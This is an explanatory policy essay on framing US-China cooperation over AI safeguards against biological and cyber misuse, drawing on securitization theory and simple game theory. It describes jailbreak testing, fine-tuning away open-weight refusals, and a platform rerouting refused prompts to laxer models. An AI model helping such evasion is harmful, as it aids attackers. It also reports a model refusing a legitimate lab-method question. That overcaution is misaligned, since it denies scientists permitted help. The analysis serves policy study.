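# Nation or humanity: how to frame international cooperation on AI safeguards against biological and cyber misuse

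## The two framings and the safeguards at issue

Modern AI models can write software, find flaws in it and answer laboratory questions at the level of a trained specialist. These abilities can also help someone break into a computer network or make a dangerous pathogen. AI companies and governments have begun to build misuse safeguards, which are measures that make it harder to use AI for a biological or cyber attack. Most of these safeguards belong to one company or one country, but models and attacks cross borders easily. Governments disagree about whether to treat the safeguards as national defences or as protection for everyone, and about whether the United States and China could build them together despite their rivalry.

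A hypothetical case illustrates the dispute. A company in China or the United States publishes a capable model for anyone to download. A criminal gang runs a copy on rented computers, uses it to break into hospitals in a third country, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. The gang is clearly guilty, but the company could have withheld the model, and its government could have required that. The makers of the hospitals' software could have fixed the security flaw sooner, and the hospitals' own government could have paid for better defences. Each of them can blame the others, and the developer's government has an extra reason not to act because the patients harmed live in another country.

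### Whose safety, and which argument

Under the national framing, AI safeguards exist to protect one's own country, and cooperation is good only where it does not help a rival catch up. Washington or Beijing would care about the hospitals mainly because the gang might target American or Chinese ones next. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this view in spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese researchers to discuss AI risk on Capitol Hill. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* records the remark alongside a transcript of the event.

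Under the humanity-wide framing, AI safeguards exist to protect all people, so states should coordinate on them even while competing elsewhere. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University and one of Sanders's guests, told the meeting that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". On this view, the hospital attack concerns everyone from the start, and the developer's government must answer for it even if none of its citizens were harmed.

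The two camps overlap more than their slogans suggest. By November 2026 Bessent expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" with China, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Xue acknowledged the rivalry and asked only for safe areas within it.

A third position, between these two, is that rivals can cooperate out of self-interest, without needing trust or a common identity. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for it in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). "Cooperation is possible when states see a self-interest in working together," he writes, and he thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get Washington and Beijing to negotiate. He favours a light arrangement in which states agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum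 safeguards and on how to respond together.

Much of the argument over framing confuses the question of what the goal is with the question of what argument will persuade governments to act. Greminger describes a danger to humanity and then, without contradiction, appeals to each state's instinct for self-preservation. An official who cares only about a national lead could just as easily speak of common humanity, because the words don't commit the official to anything. A government's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of its aims.

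The choice of argument may still affect cooperation. Securitization theory, which studies how leaders present an issue as a threat to survival, gives one reason to think that national language can harm it. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, gives a related reason in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. He argues that if Americans describe AI as a power that could end humankind and also talk of locking China out of it, Beijing may see this as a threat and grow more suspicious of US intentions, even on biological weapons. Paxton draws this possibility from the political science of misperception and gives no evidence that it has happened.

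### What the safeguards do

How well a safeguard works depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Most leading American models are closed, meaning they run on the company's own servers and users access them through an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot monitor or recall it.

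| Safeguard | What it does | Where it interrupts an attack | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of dangerous training material | The developer leaves hazardous texts and data out of training | Before the model exists | Holds until someone pays to retrain the model |
| Delayed or limited release | The developer keeps a strong model for vetted users, or gives defenders a head start | Before the attacker can get the model | Ends on the day of publication |
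| Checks on users | The company verifies customers and closes suspicious accounts | When the attacker signs up or returns | No account to check on a private copy |
| Refusals and filters | The model declines a request, or a separate program blocks it | When the attacker asks for help | Users can train refusals away and leave filters out |
| Screening of DNA orders | Firms that make synthetic DNA look for dangerous sequences and doubtful buyers | When a biological plan needs physical material | Works as before |
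| Finding and repairing software flaws | Defenders close holes in programs and networks | Before a break-in, or before it spreads | Works as before |
| Incident warnings | Companies or governments alert one another | Once something has gone wrong | Works as before |

Closed models have quickly become better at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and attackers can try again. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. Its competitor Anthropic developed separate, safeguarded models, called Claude Fable, for the wider public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that general release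 of a model as capable as Mythos would carry a risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that a little extra training undoes the refusals of open-weight models. He put more hope in removing dangerous data before training. At the time, an attacker had to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to overcome that safeguard, but Moulange expected the cost to fall to thousands within two years.

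Attackers do not need to alter a model if another company's model will answer the prompts it refuses. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a platform that resold access to Anthropic's Claude in regions where the company does not offer it. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities.

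The same gap annoys honest scientists. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a legitimate question about a diagnostic laboratory method to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and an expert gave their best answers 85%, compared with 75% for an older Claude model. The test used one harmless question and one judge, so it doesn't show whether those models would help with a weapon. It does show that strict filters can push legitimate users, too, towards less strict suppliers.

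Safeguards outside the model also have gaps. AI design tools can produce altered versions of a known toxin that evade standard DNA screening, according to Moulange. But he cites an analysis by his think tank in which compulsory screening repays its cost even if only Britain adopts it, so a government could support it on purely national grounds. The United States appears to have tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, based on a *Science* headline that Homeland Security Newswire listed in November 2026. Fixing software flaws also benefits the country that does it, and sharing information about newly found flaws can extend the benefit abroad. Incident warnings, by definition, require a partner. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as, for now, an open line between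 Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

Since every one of these measures leaks, the research organisation RAND recommends layers of them, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports.

### The cyber threat in December 2026

On December 1, 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the test. A typical run by GPT-6.2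 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It was still news in April that a model could finish AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

The test conditions favoured the attacker more than a real company's would. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, some Windows protections were inactive, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems sooner than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and he told organisations to fix flaws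 within hours, not days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and adds that separate AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

The risk to the imagined hospitals depends on when a gang can download this ability. Both Astra models are closed, and their public versions come with safeguards. But AISI thinks comparable cyber skills may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. After that, a hospital's safety would depend largely on how fast it and its suppliers can repair their systems.

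### The biological threat, and why experts disagree

Biology has no comparably clean result. The best experiment with beginners used models that are now more than a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did get further through the tasks, with more people than in the other group completing the step at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical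 task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

One reading is that hands-on skill matters more than information. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery because people learn it by failing repeatedly beside someone who already knows how. She argues that AI adds little for now because a chatbot cannot supply that experience and finding instructions was never the hard part.

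Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks and reached a different conclusion. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of bench skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which gives a success rate of 41%, respectable for beginners. Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been the abler participants, so 41% is probably an upper limit. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go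 further and argue that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

AI helps beginners a great deal, at least with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such problems from about 5% to over 17%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that novices with AI averaged 28% on a hard test of virology troubleshooting, while expert virologists had scored 22% on portions of it.

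Moulange thinks the field has focused on the wrong people. AI should most help those with intermediate skills, such as a scientist with a doctorate in a neighbouring field, because a complete beginner fails even with good advice and a top expert hardly needs it. Company reports are consistent with this view. Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These are the company's judgments of its own product, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* calls for new expert-level tests and independent assessment. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, still considers the effect of today's chatbots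 on biological risk relatively limited and worries more about specialised models trained on DNA, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting.

Nobody has shown that AI lets an untrained person make a biological weapon. The case for concern is stronger for people who already have some skill, including government scientists. Business Standard reports that, of the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, one had links to a military research institute and another involved a state-associated laboratory. All the work could have had peaceful uses, and Anthropic withheld the countries' names. Both the humanity-wide framing and the middle position draw much of their appeal from the idea that governments are on one side and non-state actors, such as gangs and terrorist cells, are on the other, but that is only partly true in biology.

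### Why two countries dominate the question

The United States and China make most of the models the rest of the world uses. American companies lead in closed models, while Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight ones, which are widely used abroad. Yang cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models. Chinese models rose from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and they accounted for about two-thirds of use in the countries OpenRouter groups as the Global South. OpenRouter is only one channel, and its customers may not be typical, but the shift toward Chinese models is clear enough. American firms such as Airbnb use them too.

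A safeguard would therefore cover most of the models a gang could want if Washington and Beijing both required it, but a gang could easily avoid it if either did not. Other countries can test models, repair their own systems and press for rules. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a global agreement and has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, The Jakarta Post reports. But the country whose hospitals the gang attacked has no say over whether the next model's weights go online.

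## The theory that national framing defeats cooperation

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars, developed securitization theory in the 1990s. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears later used it to explain why great powers often fail to act together against dangers that threaten them all. His work is the main theoretical basis for the claim that national framing defeats cooperation.

### How a problem becomes a matter of survival

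In a securitizing speech, someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something precious and asks an audience to accept measures that would normally be ruled out. If the audience agrees, the speaker has securitized the issue. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The danger need not be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of the danger was persuasive.

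The hospital attack imagined earlier could prompt two very different speeches:

| Element | National version | Humanity-wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An interior minister | The same minister, or a group of scientists |
| Thing to be protected | The nation | All people |
| Threat | A rival state whose companies publish dangerous models | Models that any gang can misuse, whoever made them |
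| Audience | Parliament and voters | Other governments and their publics |
| Exceptional measures | Secret cyber operations, a ban on the rival's models, emergency spending on domestic AI | Common limits on what any developer may publish, with foreign inspectors to check |

Both speeches describe the same break-in, but what each speaker chooses to protect determines who looks like the enemy, and so which measures seem sensible.

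Exceptional measures carry their own dangers. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that critics associate securitization with stronger executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. Governments can also do a good deal without securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare a duty to report on the training and testing of powerful models to the ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. They distinguish the language of threat, used to name an adversary and call for emergency action, from the language of risk, used to call for precaution and steady management. Governments can make the case for repairing hospital software using only the language of risk.

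Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two founders of the Copenhagen School, use "macrosecuritization" for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a political bloc or, most relevant here, humanity. In the Cold War, each side claimed to defend a whole way of life, and many local conflicts became part of that larger struggle. Buzan and Wæver expect humanity to inspire less lasting loyalty than a state does, because a state usually has a clear rival to define itself against.

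### Sears's explanation of failure

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that governments need a security policy to protect humankind as a whole from human-made dangers that could, at a minimum, cause civilisation to collapse. He thought that the two existing approaches, national security and "human security" (which centres on individual people), had serious limits against such dangers, and that the national approach could even make them worse.

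An engineered pandemic might reach this high threshold, but a ransomware attack on patient records would fall far below it. Sears's theory therefore fits biological misuse of AI better than most cyber misuse.

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Sears asks why states do not mobilise against threats to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract. He argues that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world government exists to speak and act for humanity. In each of these powers, a story about protecting humanity competes with a story about protecting the nation. The powers may reach a consensus if the humanity-wide story prevails, but if the national story does, they put their own power first, and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Which story prevails depends on how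 stable the international distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each story are and what they stand to gain, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

The thesis examines three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. It covers others more briefly, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. For Sears, an attempt at macrosecuritization begins when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action. The attempt fails if states then do too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. Gideon Futerman, who has applied the thesis to AI, reads it as counting the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons and biological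 weapons as at least partial successes.

### The atomic case

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how to control nuclear energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's report, published that March, proposed a global authority over every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that could contribute to weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. Under his version, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), an International Atomic Development Authority would own and control all dangerous activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries could carry out only harmless work, and only with the authority's licence.

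Baruch presented the plan in humanity-wide language. He told the delegates that the world faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from the period around the plan, 1944 to 1951, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

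The plan still failed. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building one while the Americans kept theirs. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, says in its foreword that the nuclear arms race followed.

On Sears's account, American and Soviet leaders came to fear each other more than they feared the weapon. But the case complicates any simple claim about the effect of language, because Baruch, an American envoy, used the humanity-wide framing in public and it did not help. Sears's defenders can reply that Baruch never persuaded the two men who mattered most. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of recent research that builds on Sears, supports this reply, reporting that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. But if Stalin never considered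 it, a better speech in New York would probably not have changed the result.

### Futerman, Aschenbrenner and the replies

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, soon after finishing his doctorate. He had already proposed a paper on superintelligence and great-power politics, according to a colleague's tribute titled *Nathan Sears*. Others had to apply his theory to the AI boom that followed.

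Futerman used the theory in 2024 against "Situational Awareness", an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must build superintelligent AI before China does. "The free world's very survival is at stake," he wrote, in a line quoted by Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity", but objected most to its treating a race as inevitable, because if enough officials believe that, they will start one.

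Aschenbrenner expected a healthy American lead to leave time for safety work. Futerman doubted that a government would use its lead for safety once it believed its survival depended on AI supremacy. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed. He also feared that secrecy would shut out the scientists most worried about safety, as he thought had happened with atomic energy.

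Readers raised several good objections. One defended Aschenbrenner's reasoning by saying that he believes researchers can solve the technical safety problem within months if their country is a year or two ahead, so he sees racing as a way to achieve safety. Another agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the humanity-wide option, but saw no proof that it was better. Others asked why anyone should think that option was politically feasible, and what alternatives were left if it was not. Futerman answered that ordinary regulation and technical standards were left, and that national security had too poor a record to be the fallback.

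Futerman wrote that macrosecuritization failure is by definition dangerous, and a reader objected that no definition can establish a fact about the world. Sears's definition of failure already includes the danger going unaddressed, so the claim that national framing causes the failure is what needs evidence. Futerman conceded that he had put the point badly and added that he could imagine states acting effectively even where macrosecuritization fails. That leaves room for Greminger's middle position, cooperation out of self-interest.

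### Two framings side by side

The two ways of talking about AI already coexist in the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the news media. They tagged passages with 30 themes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each theme appeared and which appeared together.

Government documents differed sharply. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the tagged passages and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Most scientific and technical groups instead wrote of a danger to humanity, though "Situational Awareness" was one of the exceptions.

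These counts measure vocabulary and cannot show what effect it had. A commission on national security will naturally write about armies, whatever its members think of cooperation. All the government and technical sources were American, so the study doesn't cover how Chinese officials talk.

The study is most useful for its argument about when the two framings support the same policies. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to attack its citizens with a biological weapon may order developers to limit their models' biological abilities and DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly. Its motive is national, but these measures also make people elsewhere safer. Even open hostility can have this effect. If Washington forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from criminals. The framings conflict when governments care more about beating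 a rival to transformative AI than about the dangers of AI itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of whom to protect matters less than which threat a government names and what it does about it.

The renaming of government AI institutes shows how easily people can read too much into words. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) interprets such changes as a shift in purpose, because "safety" implies a shared vulnerability and "security" a competitive advantage. But the American institute dropped "safety" without adopting "security", and the British institute still published its December 2026 warning about OpenAI's models where anyone in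 the world could read it.

### Does framing cause the failure?

Rivalry could produce both the national language and the failure to cooperate. Two governments that distrust each other will tend to describe a powerful new technology in national terms and to refuse joint control of it. In that case, changing the language would change little. Sears's theory allows for much of this, since his first condition is the distribution of power among states, which exists before leaders frame the issue.

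Still, some people use national language for reasons other than rivalry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly large AI companies adopted national-security arguments in their submissions on the US government's AI Action Plan.

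Such language may also weaken people on the other side who argue for restraint. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting in Shanghai that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it describes the kind of mechanism the theory depends on, in which one government's language changes the debate in another country.

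Other explanations don't centre on framing or rivalry. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article behind the summary that describes Truman and Stalin, puts more weight on timing. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armies and alliances around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) argues that because nuclear war is unlikely in any one year, governments and publics attend to more pressing concerns, especially when no easy solution exists. AI-assisted hacking differs because attacks are already happening. But the point about timing also applies well to AI, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

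*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) draws on nuclear weapons and climate change to argue that policymakers in a world organised around states tend to "eternalize" global threats, which seems to mean treating them as a permanent condition to live with. It finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize either danger has succeeded so far. Futerman's reading of Sears, by contrast, counts nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as partial successes. Scholars can judge the same history so differently that any pattern in their judgements is fragile.

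The small number of cases makes this worse. Even if each of Sears's three conditions could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be eight possible combinations, and he has only three detailed cases, of which the AI one is unfinished. A historian who already knows how a negotiation ended may also be tempted to use the outcome to decide which story "prevailed", which would make the theory true by construction. To guard against that, someone would have to classify the speeches before looking at the outcome.

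The superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry alone does not prevent cooperation. Humanity-wide language is not enough to produce it either, as Baruch's speech shows. Most likely, rivalry is the larger obstacle to cooperation, and national language adds to it by making exceptions harder to defend at home. Experiments that change the wording while holding the rivalry constant could measure how much it adds.

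### Who speaks for humanity?

Even if humanity-wide framing helped cooperation, someone would have to decide what humanity needs. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that whoever defines humanity's interest also gains a say over the emergency measures taken in its name, and may end up serving "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They note that powerful states have long justified violence in the name of humanity and civilisation while treating some people as less than fully human. They also doubt that extending security to the whole planet would rid it of habits formed in national security. They warn that, at the extreme, a policy of protecting everyone from every possible catastrophe could justify surveillance of everyone.

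China's leaders call the international order they favour a "community with a shared future for humanity". In September 2025 China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI at the UN Security Council, where the American representative rejected "centralized control and global governance". Soon afterwards President Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that wanted more influence over the world's rules would do these things as readily as one that sincerely wanted to protect everyone. According to China Focus, the two countries' positions were reversed only two years earlier, which suggests that neither has a fixed commitment to governing AI on humanity's behalf.

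Western claims to lead for everyone's benefit deserve the same suspicion. Aschenbrenner's "free world" leaves out most of the people a badly controlled AI would endanger. Transformer describes a strategy from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which allied democracies would pull ahead in AI and restrict rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military. Amodei may be right that this would leave most people better off, but the people affected would not have chosen it. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Scientists who warn of risks to humanity face the same objection, since no public elected them.

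A shared safeguard can still be right, but the objection is a reason to check whether its sponsor accepts the same limits as everyone else, and whether countries without leading AI companies helped write them. The country with the hospitals would have reason to reject a rule that let Washington or Beijing exempt its own firms, even if the text appealed to humanity.

Lewis-Jones, writing about nuclear weapons, tries to combine the two framings. He shares Sears's aim of putting humanity's survival first, but argues that states will adopt it only if they can also express it as their own national security. He thinks they have good grounds to do so, because a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the state along with everything else. He is less hopeful in a related conference paper, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, where he argues that concern for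 humanity must overwhelm the case for deterrence and rates the chances of global nuclear control as marginal while great powers compete.

Some AI safeguards meet his condition more easily than others. Compulsory DNA screening meets it because the benefits at home can justify the cost. Withholding an open-weight model is harder to defend to voters, because the developer's country gives up sales and influence partly to protect people abroad.

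## Which safeguards rivals gain by sharing

DNA screening can benefit a country acting alone, but withholding an open-weight model achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to define this difference precisely and to calculate how confident a government must be that its rival will adopt a safeguard too before the safeguard is worth adopting.

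### When self-interest is enough

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to make their own AI companies adopt a safeguard, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

In the first table, both governments care most about getting ahead.

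| | China requires the safeguard | China skips it |
|---|---|---|
| United States requires it | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States skips it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China requires the safeguard, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 5 by skipping it. If China skips it, the United States gets 0 by requiring it and 1 by skipping it. Skipping is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both skip it and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because the United States would still do better by cheating even if it were certain that China would cooperate.

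Repeated interaction sometimes sustains cooperation. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats, and never again after that. With these numbers, cooperating is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that each round will be followed by another. But this relies on the threat of retaliation, which is a weak remedy when cheating means publishing a model that nobody can recall.

The second table describes two governments that fear gangs and terrorists more than they value a small lead.

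| | China requires the safeguard | China skips it |
|---|---|---|
| United States requires it | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States skips it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cheating on a cooperative partner now brings a payoff of 3, less than the 4 from cooperating, because criminals can use the cheater's own published model to attack its hospitals and banks. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The only obstacle is doubt, because a side that expects the other to skip the safeguard will skip it too, even though both would rather have it.

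Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will require the safeguard. Requiring it is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, since the United States gets 4 if China does too and 0 if not. Skipping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Requiring the safeguard is therefore the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds.

The general rule depends on two quantities. Call *a* the advantage of cooperating over cheating when the other side cooperates (here 4 − 3 = 1), and *b* the loss from cooperating alone when the other side does not (here 2 − 0 = 2). If both are positive, a government should cooperate when its confidence that the other side will cooperate is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Reducing the loss from adopting a safeguard alone, so that *b* falls from 2 to 1, lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. A government might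 do this by delaying a release for two months instead of banning it. If *b* is zero or less, the government doesn't need any confidence that the other side will cooperate. According to the analysis that Moulange cites, this is true of DNA screening, at least for Britain.

American objections to cooperation sound alike but imply different payoff tables. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If he sees the payoffs that way, he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and no proof of Chinese sincerity would persuade him to cooperate. David Sacks argued instead that nobody could check whether China kept an AI commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports.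 His objection is about *p*, and either better means of checking or a costly signal, meaning an action that an insincere government would be much less willing to take, would answer it.

The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) proposes a modest way to raise *p*. Each government would learn enough about the other's fears about AI, and how the other is addressing them, that neither could still use suspicion to excuse reckless acceleration. The article does not ask either side to trust the other or sign a package deal.

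Incident warnings need even less confidence. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, says that a warning system requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to establish strategic trust first. In the terms above, *b* is small, because a government that sets up a telephone line and gets no answer has lost very little. But the line may also be of little use. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

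Nobody has measured the real payoffs of sharing safeguards, and officials in the same government may disagree about them. The payoffs probably also differ from one safeguard to the next, so it makes little sense to ask whether "AI safety" as a whole is a prisoner's dilemma.

### The most permissive model sets the level

Many misuse safeguards are weakest-link goods, meaning that whoever contributes least sets the level of protection for everyone. Similarly, a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

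In another example with invented figures, two of three equally capable models block 99% of harmful requests and the third blocks 60%. (Real refusal rates vary with the model, the subject and the test.) The average is 86%, but an attacker who can choose will use the third model, where a request has a 40% chance of getting through. Raising the first two models to 99.9% would leave that chance at 40%, while raising the third to 90% would cut it to 10%.

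Repeated attempts widen the gap. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once against a model that blocks 60% of attempts, and a 9.6% chance against one that blocks 99%. A company can interrupt the attempts by closing the attacker's account if the model runs on the company's own servers.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, calls this choice "safety arbitrage". In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he describes malicious actors seeking out the least restrictive model available in either country. The reselling platform did this automatically when it sent less restrictive models the prompts that Claude had refused. Chan proposes a common set of non-binding guidelines, including guardrails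 on cyber, chemical and biological help. Whether guidelines without penalties can work depends on which game the two governments are in. They might be enough in an assurance game, where each side only needs to know what to expect of the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma both governments would sign them and then ignore them.

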